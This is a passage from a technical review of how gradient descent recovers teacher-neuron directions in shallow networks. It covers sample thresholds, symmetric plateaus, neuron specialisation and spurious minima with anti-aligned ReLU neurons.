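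They find the same pattern in a variant that updates the readout weight on an example before updating the input weights on it. For He₃, this variant needs about d² examples when the readout's learning rate is below d^(−1/2), and about d when the rate is close to one. Gradient flow on a fixed dataset reuses every example throughout training, but its steps are infinitely small, which may explain why the best known guarantees for it still depend on the information exponent.

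### The number of examples per dimension

For the target x², both exponents are 2, so transforming the labels can't create a linear signal. Dandi and colleagues prove that if n is a fixed multiple of d, no fixed number of gradient steps gives the neuron a lasting alignment with v on such a target, even if training reuses examples. Recovery needs more steps as d grows, but the number of examples only has to be proportional to d. The constant of proportionality is what matters in practice.

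Montanari and Wang (2026), in *Phase Transitions for Feature Learning in Neural Networks*, calculate the ratio of examples n to dimension d at which gradient descent on an ordinary neuron begins to find v. They let n and d grow together with n/d fixed. Their main example is noiseless phase retrieval, y = (v·x)². The name comes from imaging, where a detector records a wave's intensity but not its phase. Here, squaring loses the sign of v·x, so alignment again ignores sign.

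The student is one neuron with no bias and an output weight fixed at one. Its activation is GeLU, a smooth variant of ReLU that multiplies its input z by the probability that a standard normal variable is below z. The weight vector starts in a random direction, and its length can change during training. Training uses all n examples at every step and minimises the Huber loss, which is quadratic for errors up to one and linear beyond that, so a few very large labels can't dominate training.

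The theory predicts a threshold at n/d ≈ 6.0. Montanari and Wang checked this in 1,000 to 4,000 dimensions, with 60 runs per setting, and counted a run as a success if the alignment reached 0.5. The success rate jumped from near zero to near one at about the predicted ratio.

The best known algorithm needs a ratio of only 1/2. It is a spectral method, meaning it builds a matrix from the data and takes one of its eigenvectors as the estimate. Below 1/2, no method achieves weak recovery. In 10,000 dimensions, the neuron therefore needs about 60,000 examples for a task that is possible with little more than 5,000.

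Part of this gap comes from the random start. When Montanari and Wang started gradient descent from the spectral method's estimate instead, the ratio needed fell about fivefold. The threshold also depends on the activation. For 9(1 − exp(−z²/9)), which is close to z² near zero, the predicted threshold is 3.6, and simulations again matched it.

### How curvature reveals the direction

Learning happens in two stages. In the first few steps, the gradient is large but has almost no component along v, so the neuron can only fit accidental features of the training set. The gradient then becomes small, and the curvature of the training loss determines where the weights go.

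The Hessian describes this curvature. Here it is the matrix of second derivatives with respect to the weights, not the inputs as in the weight-recovery algorithm of Fornasier and colleagues. For one neuron it has the form

H = (1/n) Σ gᵢxᵢxᵢᵀ

where the number gᵢ depends on the label yᵢ and on the neuron's current response to xᵢ. Large labels belong to examples with a large component along v, in either direction. The untrained neuron's output is far too low on those examples, which tends to make their gᵢ negative. The loss therefore tends to curve downwards along v more than along other directions.

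With few examples, sampling noise hides this tendency. The eigenvalues of H fill a continuous band, and none of the eigenvectors at its lower end stays aligned with v as d grows. Above a critical value of n/d, one negative eigenvalue separates from the band, and its eigenvector's alignment with v doesn't shrink as d grows.

A negative eigenvalue means the neuron is at a saddle, where any small displacement along the eigenvector grows exponentially. The random start gives a displacement of about 1/√d, which takes a time of order log d to become large. This is the log d in the p = 2 row of the first table.

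In effect, gradient descent runs a spectral method. The best spectral method uses the numbers gᵢ that make v easiest to detect, whereas gradient descent uses the ones set by the loss and the activation, which is why the neuron needs so much more data. The early fitting raises the amount of data needed further. At the random start, the informative eigenvector appears once n/d exceeds about 4.35. After ten steps this threshold is 5.85, and it then levels off near 6.

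### Training loss falls first, alignment later

In one run, Montanari and Wang used 87,500 examples in 5,000 dimensions (n/d = 17.5). The training loss soon began to fall, but until around step 80 the loss on new data stayed near its initial value and the alignment with v stayed near zero. As the alignment then rose almost to 1, the loss on new data dropped and the gap between the two losses closed.

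Researchers call this delayed improvement on new data grokking. Here we can see its cause. The training loss falls early because the neuron fits chance patterns in the sample, and the test loss falls later because the neuron learns v.

Both losses levelled off at about 0.6 because a single GeLU neuron can't reproduce a parabola. The student still recovered the direction almost perfectly, whereas the rotated squaring networks had zero error but the wrong directions.

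The length of the delay depends on how far n/d is above the threshold. Further runs in 5,000 dimensions gave these results:

| n/d | What happened |
|---|---|
| 5 | Alignment stayed near zero throughout |
| 10 | Alignment rose after about 300 steps |
| 15 | Alignment rose after about 100 steps |
| 50 | Alignment rose quickly, with almost no gap between training and test loss |

Just above the threshold, the informative eigenvalue is barely outside the band, so growth along its eigenvector is slow. Far above the threshold, growth is fast and the sample is too large for the neuron to fit many of its chance patterns, so there is little delay.

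Montanari and Wang prove that, for any fixed number of steps, as n and d grow, the neuron's alignment with v tends to zero and the Hessian has an informative eigenvector above the threshold for that step but not below it. Extending this result to late times requires assuming that the limiting dynamics settle down. They estimate the figure of 6.0 numerically, by solving the equations for the first 25 steps and extrapolating.

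They do not prove that gradient descent then follows the eigenvector all the way to v, which takes on the order of log d steps. Their proofs cover only a number of steps that stays fixed as d grows. The link between the Hessian's threshold and actual learning is therefore a hypothesis, though the simulations support it well, since the success rate jumps at the predicted threshold for two quite different activations. In 5,000 dimensions log d is only about 8.5, so the two stages overlap, and a neuron may sometimes succeed at a ratio slightly below the threshold. The theory also covers networks with very many neurons, but the case of a few neurons is still open.

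## Two or more teacher neurons, from their average to each direction

The average gradient always lies along the one true direction when there is a single teacher neuron, but with several it is a sum of pulls towards v₁, …, vₖ. A student neuron can then end up at one of these directions or between them. Which of these happens depends mainly on the degree of the signal.

Take one student neuron of length one and k teacher directions at right angles to each other, and let uⱼ be the student's alignment with teacher j. Suppose that only the degree-n term of the Hermite expansion matters, with a positive coefficient c, and that no other student neuron affects the error. The loss is then a constant minus c Σ uⱼⁿ, and gradient flow gives

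duⱼ/dt = nc(uⱼⁿ⁻¹ − uⱼS), with S = Σ uᵢⁿ

This is a special case of the equations in Şimşek and colleagues. S is the same for every teacher, so it drops out of a comparison between two of them. As long as both alignments are positive,

d/dt ln(u₁/u₂) = nc(u₁ⁿ⁻² − u₂ⁿ⁻²)

Let u₁ be the larger alignment. For n = 1 the right-hand side is negative, so the ratio falls towards 1 and the neuron ends at the average of the teacher directions. For n = 2 it is zero, so the neuron rotates into the teacher subspace but keeps its initial mixture of directions. For n ≥ 3 it is positive, so the ratio grows and the neuron ends at the nearest teacher direction.

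An untrained ReLU neuron receives a signal that is almost entirely of degree one. It should therefore move first toward the average of the teacher directions, and something else must then separate the neurons.

### An easy direction and a hard one

Li and colleagues work this out for the smallest case. The teacher is ReLU(v₁·x) + ReLU(v₂·x), the student has the same form, and gradient flow on the population loss adjusts the student's input weights from a small start. Two perpendicular directions describe the teacher plane: the bisector, along v₁ + v₂, and the splitting direction, along v₁ − v₂. Let z₁ and z₂ be the input's coordinates along them. For teachers at 90°, the target is

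f*(x) = ReLU((z₁ + z₂)/√2) + ReLU((z₁ − z₂)/√2)

= 0.80 + 0.71z₁ + 0.20(z₁² − 1) + 0.20(z₂² − 1) + terms of degree four and higher

Changing the sign of z₂ only swaps the two ReLUs, so z₂ can't appear to an odd power. The signal along the bisector is linear, but the signal along the splitting direction begins at quadratic order and is far weaker at a random start.

This depends on the two teacher neurons having equal readouts. If the readouts were 2 and 1, the linear signal would point along 2v₁ + v₂, which is 18° from the bisector, and would already be closer to v₁ than to v₂.

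The leap exponent extends the information exponent to targets with several directions. Abbe, Boix-Adserà and Misiakiewicz (2023) introduced it as leap complexity in *SGD learning on neural networks*. If the relevant coordinates are found one at a time, the leap to a new coordinate is its lowest degree among the Hermite expansion terms that contain it and no other coordinate still to be found. The leap exponent is the largest leap in the order that makes this largest leap as small as possible.

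For example, z₁ + z₁z₂ has leap exponent 1 because the linear term reveals z₁, and z₂ then appears to the first power in z₁z₂. z₁z₂ alone has leap exponent 2 because no term reveals either coordinate by itself. The two-ReLU target also has leap exponent 2, with a leap of 1 to the bisector and a leap of 2 to the splitting direction. *On Learning Gaussian Multi-index Models with Gradient Flow* (Bietti, Bruna and Pillaud-Vivien, 2023) shows that the largest leap determines how long training on the population loss takes.

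A small leap exponent guarantees only that training recovers the subspace. The target x₁² + x₂² also has leap exponent 2, but training cannot recover its directions. Two ReLU teachers at a right angle are an easy case because the linear and quadratic terms together determine the directions of two neurons. With three or more teacher neurons, higher-degree terms are also needed.

### Collapse while the weights are small

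The squared error contains a term for the correlation between student and teacher, which is proportional to the lengths of the student's weight vectors, and a term for the interaction between student neurons, which is proportional to products of those lengths. If every length is 0.001, the interaction is about a thousand times smaller than the correlation. Each neuron then trains as if the others were absent, and its weight vector turns toward the direction where its output correlates best with the labels.

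For two ReLU teachers at 90°, the average product of the target and a unit-length neuron is 0.755 if the neuron lies on the bisector and 0.659 if it matches one of the teachers. Li and colleagues prove that the average direction is the unique best one for any number of unit-length teachers with equal pairwise angles of at most 90°. For two teachers, it remains the best up to about 127.5°. Training on the correlation term alone could therefore never separate unit-length student neurons, no matter how many there were or how long training lasted.

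A student neuron's direction turns at a speed inversely proportional to its length, so a very short neuron reaches the bisector long before it has grown. The growth then takes a fixed time. When the teacher neurons are 90° apart, the sum R of the two student neurons' lengths follows dR/dt = 1.51 − R and gets 95 per cent of the way to 1.51 in three time units. The difference between the lengths doesn't change.

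Boursier and Flammarion (2025), in *Early Alignment in Two-Layer Networks Training is a Two-Edged Sword*, show that this early alignment isn't special to two neurons or Gaussian inputs. They study ReLU networks of any width on a general finite dataset. When the initial weights have scale λ, there is a first phase whose duration is proportional to ln(1/λ), in which the weights stay small while almost all neurons that remain active turn towards a few key directions. For the squared loss, these are the directions where the correlation between labels and neuron output,

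G(w) = (1/n) Σ yᵢ ReLU(wᵢ′·xᵢ), with wᵢ′ = w for every example,

has a local maximum over vectors of length one, or a local minimum for neurons with negative readouts. The theorem requires data in general position and a G without saddle points. Most earlier studies that followed training from start to finish had only one or two such directions.

The collapse can be permanent, which is why the title calls early alignment a two-edged sword. Boursier and Flammarion construct a simple dataset on which gradient flow from a small start ends at a stationary point with avoidable error, even with infinitely many neurons and unlimited time. The neurons initially pointed in all directions, but early alignment removed directions that the network needed later. For two ReLU teachers, whether the pair recovers depends on the kind of point it reaches on the bisector.

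### The saddle on the bisector

When both student neurons lie on the bisector, they act as one neuron of length R. Its average squared output is R²/2 and its correlation with the target is 0.755R. For teachers at 90°, the squared error is therefore

1.318 − 1.511R + R²/2

The error is smallest at R = 1.511, where it is 0.177. If the lengths are equal, each neuron has length 0.755 and weights (0.53, 0.53) in the teacher's coordinates. This is the student in the first table with both neurons on the bisector.

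Training has now removed 87 per cent of the initial error, but the student has not found both directions. The student–student block of the overlap matrix shows that its two neurons are parallel to each other. Each has an alignment of 0.71 with both teachers, which is far above chance in high dimensions, so someone who looked only at the best alignments might conclude that the student had found both.

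The pair can leave this point because the two student neurons duplicate each other's output. Suppose both have length r and turn away from the bisector by a small angle ε, in opposite directions within the teacher plane. According to Li and colleagues' formula for the loss, the smaller overlap between the students lowers the loss by r²ε², while their weaker correlation with the labels raises it by 0.31rε² in total.

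The correlation term is stronger and pushes the neurons together until their length r reaches about 0.31, after which the interaction is stronger and pushes them apart. At the saddle, where r = 0.755, splitting lowers the loss by 0.57ε² through the interaction and raises it by only 0.23ε² through the correlation term. The same loss therefore makes the neurons first collapse and then split, solely because their length changes.

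Near the saddle, the distance between the two neurons along the splitting direction grows exponentially at a rate of 2 sin(α/2)/(πr), where α is the angle between the teachers. At 90° the rate is 0.60, so the distance doubles every 1.2 time units. The neurons can also move apart at right angles to the teacher plane, since this also reduces their overlap, but the growth rate is half as large. A pair that separates mainly in this direction moves towards another saddle, the tilted student of the first table.

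### How long the split takes

A random start gives the pair only a tiny initial separation along the splitting direction, about 1/√d of the length of the weights. If each initial weight has typical size σ, the time until the pair visibly splits is

(1/μ − 1) ln(1/σ) + ½ ln d

up to a bounded error, where μ is the growth rate above. Raising the dimension from a thousand to a million adds about 3.5 time units. Li and colleagues tested this with σ = 0.0001 and found that the time grew in proportion to ln d with a slope close to one half. The time from the split to the full solution hardly depended on d. This is the same pattern as for a single neuron with information exponent 2: the dimension affects the time to find the hard direction, not the time to finish.

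The theorem behind this formula assumes that the two neurons start on opposite sides of the bisector, which happens in half of all random starts, and that both lean somewhat towards the bisector. It also requires σ to shrink slightly faster than 1/d. The probability that a random Gaussian start meets all these conditions doesn't vanish as d grows, but it isn't close to one.

Two other theorems apply to nearly all initializations but give no convergence times. One covers teacher neurons at any angle up to 90° to each other. It shows that wherever the gradient vanishes and both student weight vectors are non-zero, the student either matches the teacher exactly or is at a saddle point with a direction of strictly negative curvature. So the population loss has no spurious minimum among such students. This settles Tian's 2017 conjecture for these angles.

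The other theorem shows that gradient flow converges to the teacher's two directions, in either order, from all starting points except a set with probability zero. The initial weights need not be small. Both results hold for the population loss with exactly two neurons on each side. They don't cover finite datasets, where sampling noise can hide a direction of negative curvature, or teacher neurons more than 90° apart. A larger network can have spurious minima even on the population loss.

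### The plateau that physicists found first

The idea that neurons first learn the same thing and then specialise goes back to 1995. In *Dynamics of On-Line Gradient Descent Learning for Multilayer Neural Networks*, Saad and Solla derived equations for how the entire overlap matrix changes during online training. The equations become exact as the number of inputs grows. Their main example has three student neurons and three perpendicular teacher neurons. All readouts are one, and the activation is erf(z/√2), an S-shaped curve similar to tanh.

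The error dropped quickly, stayed on a plateau for a long time, and then fell to zero. On the plateau, all three student neurons have the same weight vector. For K student and K teacher neurons and a small learning rate, every student–student inner product equals 1/(2K − 1), and every student–teacher inner product equals 1/√(K(2K − 1)). For K = 3 these are 0.20 and 0.26, so each student has an alignment of 0.58 with all three teachers.

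The loss on this plateau is 0.0203, compared with 0.5 for a student that always outputs zero, so the student explains 96 per cent of the variance of the teacher's output before it has distinguished any of the three directions. This is possible because an S-shaped curve is almost a straight line near zero, and a sum of linear neurons depends only on the sum of their weights.

For the network to leave the plateau, each student's overlap with one teacher has to rise while its overlaps with the others fall. A small change of this kind has no first-order effect on the loss, so the loss curve stays flat while the neurons are already separating. For K = 3 and a learning rate of 0.1, the difference between the overlaps grows by a factor of about 2.7 every 217 examples per input dimension. With many neurons, the time this growth takes is proportional to K.

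In Saad and Solla's simulation, the initial overlaps were below 10⁻¹², much smaller than the roughly 1/√d of an ordinary random start. This made the plateau longer.

The plateau is also longer when the teachers point in similar directions. Inoue, Park and Okada found in *On-Line Learning Theory of Soft Committee Machines with Correlated Hidden Units* that ordinary gradient descent takes longer to break the symmetry as the correlation between the teacher vectors rises. Similarly, the growth rate for two ReLU neurons falls from 0.60 when the teachers are 90° apart to 0.17 when they are 30° apart. The plateau also depends on the training method. At a very low learning rate, Inoue and colleagues found no plateau with natural gradient descent, which rescales each step according to how much it changes the network's output.

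A similar plateau occurs in convolutional networks, which apply the same small set of weights at many positions of the input. In *The role of locality and weight sharing in convolutional neural networks* (2026), a student with several equivalent solutions first settles at a point symmetric between them and leaves it after a time of order log d. If there is only one solution, the student reaches it without having to break a symmetry.

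### Students that do not interact

Şimşek and colleagues remove both causes of this two-stage behaviour. Their target activation has no Hermite terms of degree one or two, so nothing draws a neuron to the average when the teachers are perpendicular. They also train on the correlation term alone and keep every student at length one, so the students do not repel or otherwise affect each other.

For perpendicular teachers and a target activation with a single Hermite term of degree three or higher, they prove that each student converges to the teacher it was closest to at the start. The reason is the rule for n ≥ 3 above. Suppose the degree is three and a student starts with alignments of 0.04 and 0.03 with two teachers. By the time the larger alignment reaches 0.5, the smaller is about 0.1, and it then falls to zero. Simulations with two teachers in 1,000 dimensions agreed with this result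 for degrees three and four. With a pure degree-two target, the student ended at a mixture of both directions.

If the activation isn't even, the proof requires the student's initial alignment with every teacher to be positive. With k teachers, a random start satisfies this with probability 2⁻ᵏ, or about one in a million for 20 teachers. Even activations don't need this condition, because only the size of the alignment matters.

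Recovering all the directions is then a matter of luck at the start. Each random student is nearest to any given teacher with probability 1/k, so the chance that n students miss at least one teacher is at most

k(1 − 1/k)ⁿ ≤ k exp(−n/k)

The chance that at least one teacher has no student becomes small once the number of students, n, is somewhat larger than k ln k, where k is the number of teachers. For 200 teachers, k ln k is about 1,060, and 2,120 students bring that chance below 0.5 per cent. With only 200 students, about 73 teachers would have no student on average, and with 800 students, about four still would.

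Interaction between the students would help here. Şimşek and colleagues compared the correlation loss with the full squared loss on a network with two teachers and ten students, all of which started closer to the same teacher. With the correlation loss, no student found the other teacher. With the full squared loss, repulsion between the students pushed some of them away from the occupied direction, and the network found both teachers.

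### When the average becomes a minimum

Perpendicular teachers are a favourable case. Suppose instead that every pair of teachers has the same inner product β ≥ 0. By symmetry, the gradient doesn't turn a student that lies on the teachers' average direction, so the student moves away from that direction only if a small displacement from it grows.

Tilting the student brings it closer to some teachers and further from others. For a target of degree p ≥ 3, the gain from the nearer teachers exceeds the loss from the others, but the student also gives up some of its alignment with the component that all the teachers share. A second-order expansion of the loss shows that the displacement grows if

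(p − 1)(1 − β) > 1 + (k − 1)β

Solving for β gives the threshold that Şimşek and colleagues prove:

β_c = c/(c + k), with c = p − 2

The constant c is the signal's degree minus two. At degree two, the signal does not push a neuron toward any one of several perpendicular teachers. A higher degree more strongly favors one large alignment over several moderate ones, so it allows more overlap between the teachers.

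For ten teachers and a degree-three target, β_c = 1/11 ≈ 0.09, which corresponds to an angle of about 85°. At β = 0.05, the two sides of the inequality are 1.9 and 1.45, so the average is a saddle and neurons can leave it. At β = 0.2, the sides are 1.6 and 2.8, so the average is a local minimum. With 200 teachers, the threshold falls to 0.005. If the target mixes several degrees, the average is certainly a saddle when β is below the value given by the lowest degree, and certainly a minimum when β is above the value given by the highest.

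In simulations with two teachers, student neurons began converging to the average once β was only slightly above β_c, even though a local minimum doesn't have to attract neurons from far away. Adding more students wouldn't help, since each follows the same equation independently.

Overlap between the teachers isn't enough to cause this failure by itself. Two ReLU teachers at 30° have an inner product of 0.87, far above the threshold of 0.33 for two teachers with a degree-three target, but gradient flow on the squared loss still separates the students from almost every starting point. The comparison isn't exact because the activations differ, but the ReLU students repel each other, while those in the degree-three case don't.

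### Many features of unequal strength

Oko, Song and colleagues (2024), in *Learning sum of diverse features*, extend nearest-teacher convergence to a number of features M that grows with the dimension d. The target is a sum of M polynomials, each depending on its own direction. The polynomials are unknown in advance and may differ, but they all have the same information exponent p > 2. The directions must be nearly perpendicular, with inner products no larger than about 1/M, and M can be at most about √d.

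As in Şimşek and colleagues' network, the students don't interact while training adjusts their input weights. Oko and colleagues prove that, for every feature, some students reach an alignment as close to 1 as desired. This takes about M·d^(p−1) examples in online training, M times as many as for one feature. A separate fit then adjusts the readouts, and a penalty in that fit can remove the students that did not align.

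When features differ in strength, students are less likely to learn the weaker ones. If p = 3 and one feature has half the leading coefficient of another, a student learns the weaker feature only if it starts at least twice as aligned with it as with the stronger one, and in a large set of features few students do. The theorem therefore requires a number of students that grows as M^(C + 1/2), where M is the number of features and C is the ratio of the largest coefficient to the smallest, raised to the power 2/(p − 2). With 16 features of equal strength, M^(C + 1/2) is 64. If the strongest is twice as strong as the weakest and p = 3, it rises to about 262,000. These figures leave out constants, logarithmic factors and the dependence on the desired accuracy, and the theorem doesn't show that this many students are necessary.

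In an experiment with 16 perpendicular directions in 64 dimensions, Oko and colleagues gave each feature the activation z³ − 3z and trained 8,192 ReLU neurons on a million fresh examples. The neurons had random biases, which supply the degree-three term that a ReLU neuron lacks without a bias. Some neurons ended up almost perfectly aligned with one direction each. The same kind of network, scaled so that its weights barely moved during training, showed no alignment.

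For features that have linear or quadratic parts, Oko and colleagues propose first fitting a quadratic function to the labels and subtracting it. This removes the terms that would otherwise draw the neurons to the average of the true directions or leave them at a mixture of them.

### Competition from an ordinary start

Most networks in practice have low-degree terms, interacting neurons and initial weights that aren't tiny. *Learning Orthogonal Multi-Index Models Beyond Small Initialization* (Zhou, Xu and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to this case. Its teacher neurons are perpendicular and its activation is even, for example the absolute value, so there is still no linear term to pull the neurons toward the teachers' average. But the quadratic term is present, and the network trains on the full squared loss, starting from weight vectors of length about one.

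The network provably learns the target in order of degree. It first fits the average output, then the quadratic part, which reveals the subspace spanned by the teacher directions, and finally the higher-degree terms, which identify the individual directions. With r teacher neurons, these stages end at times of roughly 1/r, 1 and r, up to logarithmic factors. For absolute-value activations, the quadratic part accounts for 88 per cent of the variance, and the network spends most of its training time on the remaining 12 per cent.

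In this network, each neuron's squared length acts as its readout, and the average output depends only on the sum of the squared lengths. Once the average is right, that sum can hardly change, so the neurons compete in the later stages, because one can grow only if others shrink. Squared length first moves from irrelevant directions into the teacher subspace, and then from neurons that mix teacher directions to neurons close to a single teacher direction.

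The theorem covers a slightly modified gradient flow with weight decay. It requires at least d³ student neurons, somewhat more than d³ examples, and roughly between log² d and log³ d teacher neurons. Ordinary gradient descent went through the same stages in a much smaller experiment, with 20 teachers, 250 students, 100 dimensions and 50,000 examples.

The different outcomes come from differences in the signal, the interaction between students and the angles between teachers.

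| Setting | Where the students go | Assumption responsible |
|---|---|---|
| Two ReLU teachers, very small student weights | The average | A linear signal and negligible interaction |
| The same network once the weights have grown | One teacher each | Repulsion between the students |
| Perpendicular teachers, pure degree-two signal, no interaction | A mixture fixed by the start | The signal is the same for every rotation within the subspace |
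| Perpendicular teachers, signal of degree three or higher, no interaction | The nearest teacher, so some teachers may be missed | No low-degree signal |
| The same signal, but equal inner products well above β_c | The average | Overlap between the teachers, without repulsion to offset it |
| Perpendicular teachers, even activation, squared loss | The subspace, then each direction | A quadratic signal followed by higher degrees |

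## Students as wide as the teacher and the directions they miss

A student network with two ReLU neurons learns the directions of a two-neuron ReLU teacher from almost any starting point. *No spurious local minima in a two hidden unit Relu network* (Luo, Wu and Lee, 2018) also reports that every local minimum for such a network is global. With more neurons, a student as wide as its teacher can still copy it exactly, but gradient descent can settle at a spurious local minimum where some teacher direction has no matching student neuron.

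Safran and Shamir (2018), in *Spurious Local Minima are Common in Two-Layer ReLU Neural Networks*, proved that spurious local minima exist when teacher and student both have between 6 and 20 neurons. Their setting is very favourable, with perpendicular teacher directions of length one, readouts fixed at one, no biases, Gaussian inputs and the population loss.

They had no formula for the points where the gradient vanishes, so they let gradient descent find candidates. They ran it until it stopped at a high loss, then proved that a true minimum lay nearby. Suppose the gradient at the stopping point is no longer than ε, the loss curves upwards in every direction with curvature at least λ, and B bounds the third derivatives. Moving a distance t in any direction then changes the loss by at least

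−εt + λt²/2 − Bt³/6

If ε is small enough, this is positive for some t. The loss is then higher everywhere on a sphere of radius t than at its centre, so the lowest point inside the sphere is a local minimum. A computer checked the inequalities with guaranteed precision, and in every case the minimum was within two millionths of the stopping point.

The result extends to any larger input dimension. It also extends to nearly all random Gaussian teachers in high dimensions, because random directions are almost perpendicular there. Safran and Shamir found no spurious minima with fewer than six neurons. They also tried students wider than the teacher, with 1,000 random starts for each pair of widths up to 20. Spurious minima were much rarer with one extra neuron, and they found none with two or more.

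### Equations for the overlaps

The computer-assisted proof shows that the traps exist, but not what they look like. Huang and colleagues work this out from the overlap matrix. Let Rᵢₙ = wᵢ·vₙ be the inner product of student i with teacher n, and Qᵢₖ = wᵢ·wₖ that of two students. If f* is the teacher's output and f the student's, gradient flow gives

dRᵢₙ/dt = average of (f* − f) · 1(wᵢ·x > 0) · (vₙ·x)

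where the middle factor is 1 when student i is active and 0 otherwise. The overlap with teacher n therefore grows if, on the inputs that activate student i, the network's output is too low where vₙ·x is positive. The equation for Qᵢₖ has the same form, with wₖ in place of vₙ and a second term that swaps i and k.

Writing out f* and f as sums of neurons leaves averages of 1(a > 0) · b · ReLU(c), where a, b and c are jointly Gaussian. Each of these equals

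(1/2π) [C_bc (π − θ) + C_ab √(C_cc/C_aa) sin θ]

Here C_ab is the covariance of a and b, and θ is the angle between the weight vectors that produce a and c. All these covariances are entries of the overlap matrix, so the equations depend only on that matrix. The possible resting points are the solutions where both derivatives are zero.

For 17 students and 17 teachers this still leaves 442 unknowns. In each minimum that Huang and colleagues found in simulations, k₁ student neurons had a negative inner product with their matched teacher, and the rest had a positive one. Huang and colleagues call the first group anti-aligned. Neurons within each group were interchangeable, which reduces the unknowns to 11, six for R and five for Q. Newton's method solves the resulting equations, and the predicted losses match the levels at which simulated runs stopped.

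Relabelling perpendicular teachers doesn't change the problem, and Arjevani and Field showed in 2019 that the spurious minima keep most of this symmetry. They analysed the curvature of families of such minima in *Analytic Study of Families of Spurious Minima in Two-Layer ReLU Neural Networks* (2021). According to Huang and colleagues, Arjevani and Field's symmetry classes correspond to the values of k₁, which is why the final losses fall on separate levels instead of a continuous range.

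### One reversed neuron and sixteen that lean

According to Huang and colleagues, an anti-aligned neuron doesn't turn round because the other neurons adjust to offset its error, and this adjustment then holds it in place. We can work through an example using the identity ReLU(z) − ReLU(−z) = z, which also explained the reversed zero-sum students. Suppose the 17 teachers lie along the first 17 axes, and students 2 to 17 match their teachers but student 1 points along −v₁. The student network's output is then too low by exactly x₁, so the mean squared error is 1.

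The student's other 16 neurons can supply the missing x₁. If a small multiple f of v₁ is added to the weights of each, each contributes an extra f·x₁ when it is active, which is half the time. Together they contribute about 8f·x₁. With f = 2/17 ≈ 0.12, this is close to x₁, and the error falls to 0.06. The teacher's output has a variance of 5.8, so the student explains about 99 per cent of it.

Student 1 has also become useful. The leaning neurons supply roughly x₁ on every input, including those where x₁ is negative and the teacher's first neuron outputs zero. There the reversed neuron cancels their contribution. The same Gaussian integrals give the error for each combination:

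| First student | Lean of the other 16 towards v₁ | Mean squared error |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | None | 0 |
| Reversed | None | 1.00 |
| Reversed | 0.12 each | 0.06 |
| Removed | 0.12 each | 0.43 |
| Correct | 0.12 each | 0.94 |

To reach zero error, the first student has to reverse and the others have to stop leaning. Either change alone makes the error many times larger, so gradient descent makes neither. (The student in the third row is a simplified version of the minimum with k₁ = 1. At the exact minimum the other weights shift slightly too, which lowers the error further.)

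Sixteen of the 17 teachers have a student with an alignment of 0.99. The first teacher has no student with an alignment above 0.12, but it looks perfectly recovered if one ignores sign, so a best-match score that squares the overlaps would miss this failure.

When more neurons are anti-aligned, fewer aligned ones have to compensate for them, and beyond some number the arrangement becomes unstable. The mechanism also depends on the activation. In a few runs with 12 neurons and weights of fixed length, Huang and colleagues saw anti-aligned neurons with leaky ReLU, which multiplies negative inputs by 0.01 instead of setting them to zero, but none with the S-shaped erf activation.

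### How often one or two extra neurons help

Huang and colleagues integrated the overlap equations from 10,000 random starts with 17 perpendicular teachers. The table gives the percentage of runs that ended with each number of anti-aligned neurons. Runs that ended with zero reached the global minimum.

| Anti-aligned neurons | 17 students | 18 students | 19 students |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 13.09 | 59.29 | 99.63 |
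| 1 | 27.52 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| 2 | 29.05 | 2.10 | 0.05 |
| 3 | 18.94 | 10.83 | 0.31 |
| 4 | 7.55 | 8.99 | 0.00 |

With 17 students, most runs therefore miss between one and three teachers. With 18, runs with exactly one anti-aligned neuron disappear completely.

The worked example shows why. We add an eighteenth neuron of length c along v₁, and shrink the reversed neuron to length 1 − c and every lean by the same factor. As c grows from 0 to 1, the average contribution along v₁ hardly changes, and the error falls from 0.06 to 0.015 at c = 0.5 and to 0 at c = 1. A single neuron can't make this change, because it would have to point along v₁ and −v₁ at once.

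Huang and colleagues tested whether the minima were stable by adding small random changes to the weights at a minimum and continuing training. With 17 student neurons the network returned to the minimum, but with one more neuron it moved away. They also cite a 2021 proof by Safran, Yehudai and Shamir that splitting a neuron in two can turn such a minimum into a saddle. Arjevani and Field study the same effect in *Annihilation of Spurious Minima in Two-Layer ReLU Networks* (2022) and find that extra width removes only some of the families of minima.

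The minima with two or more anti-aligned neurons that remain at 18 students differ from the old minima with an idle neuron added. In the solutions that Huang and colleagues describe, the extra neuron overlaps equally with every teacher neuron whose student is reversed. It partly aligns with each of them but matches none, since a vector equally aligned with two perpendicular directions can have an alignment of at most 0.71 with each.

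One extra neuron also helps less as the networks grow. In a separate set of 10,000 starts per width, students as wide as the teacher reached the global minimum in 98.8 per cent of runs with 6 neurons, 66.4 per cent with 10, 21.8 per cent with 15 and 5.2 per cent with 20. With one extra student neuron, the rate was 97.3 per cent for 10 teacher neurons, 75.4 per cent for 15 and 44.2 per cent for 19. These results don't suggest that a fixed number of extra neurons would be enough for a teacher with hundreds of neurons.

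The exact rates for the wider students are uncertain, because Huang and colleagues report three sets of figures for 17 teachers that don't agree:

| Students | Sorted by anti-aligned neurons | Comparison of training methods | Replication of Safran and Shamir |
|---|---|---|---|
| 17 | 13.09% | 13.25% | 13.18% |
| 18 | 59.29% | 64.18% | 57.50% |
| 19 | 99.63% | 77.50% | not reported |

The paper doesn't explain the differences. They are too large to be due to chance, since the standard error with 10,000 starts is at most half a percentage point. A likely cause is how unfinished runs were counted. In the replication, 5.62 per cent of the runs with 18 students counted as neither a local nor a global minimum. If all of them were on their way to the global minimum, the rate would be 63.12 per cent, close to the 64.18 in the middle column.

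The same explanation is plausible at 19 students. A run can have no anti-aligned neurons while its loss is still above the cutoff for success, perhaps because the surplus neurons shrink slowly. If more than a fifth of such runs were stuck at spurious minima, Safran and Shamir should have seen around 200 in their 1,000 starts, but they saw none. Training the readouts as well as the input weights also gave 99.48 per cent. So 99.63 per cent is probably closer to the share of runs that would eventually succeed, but only a rerun with one stopping rule could confirm this.

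The loss levels and the two groups of neurons remained visible in simulations with random teachers in 196, 392 and 784 dimensions, although the levels became blurred. The analysis also applies to online training in the limit of a small learning rate.

Forcing every student neuron to keep length one causes the opposite failure, a high loss despite correct directions. With 19 students and 17 teachers, the best solutions matched all 17 directions almost perfectly, but half the mean squared error never fell below about 0.355. The two surplus neurons couldn't shrink, so they kept adding output that the teacher didn't have. Judged by loss alone, this student would seem to have learned less than the one with a reversed neuron.

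### Easy and hard teachers

Perpendicular teachers with equal readouts are a special case. Sandbrink and colleagues varied the teacher while training biases and readouts along with the input weights. They compared three kinds of teacher:

- **Maximally dissimilar** teachers have directions spread as far apart as possible. Half of the readouts are +1 and half are −1.
- **Standard** teachers have random Gaussian weights, random readouts and no biases.
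- **Minimally dissimilar** teachers have directions within 22.5° of a common axis. All readouts are +1 and the biases are evenly spaced.

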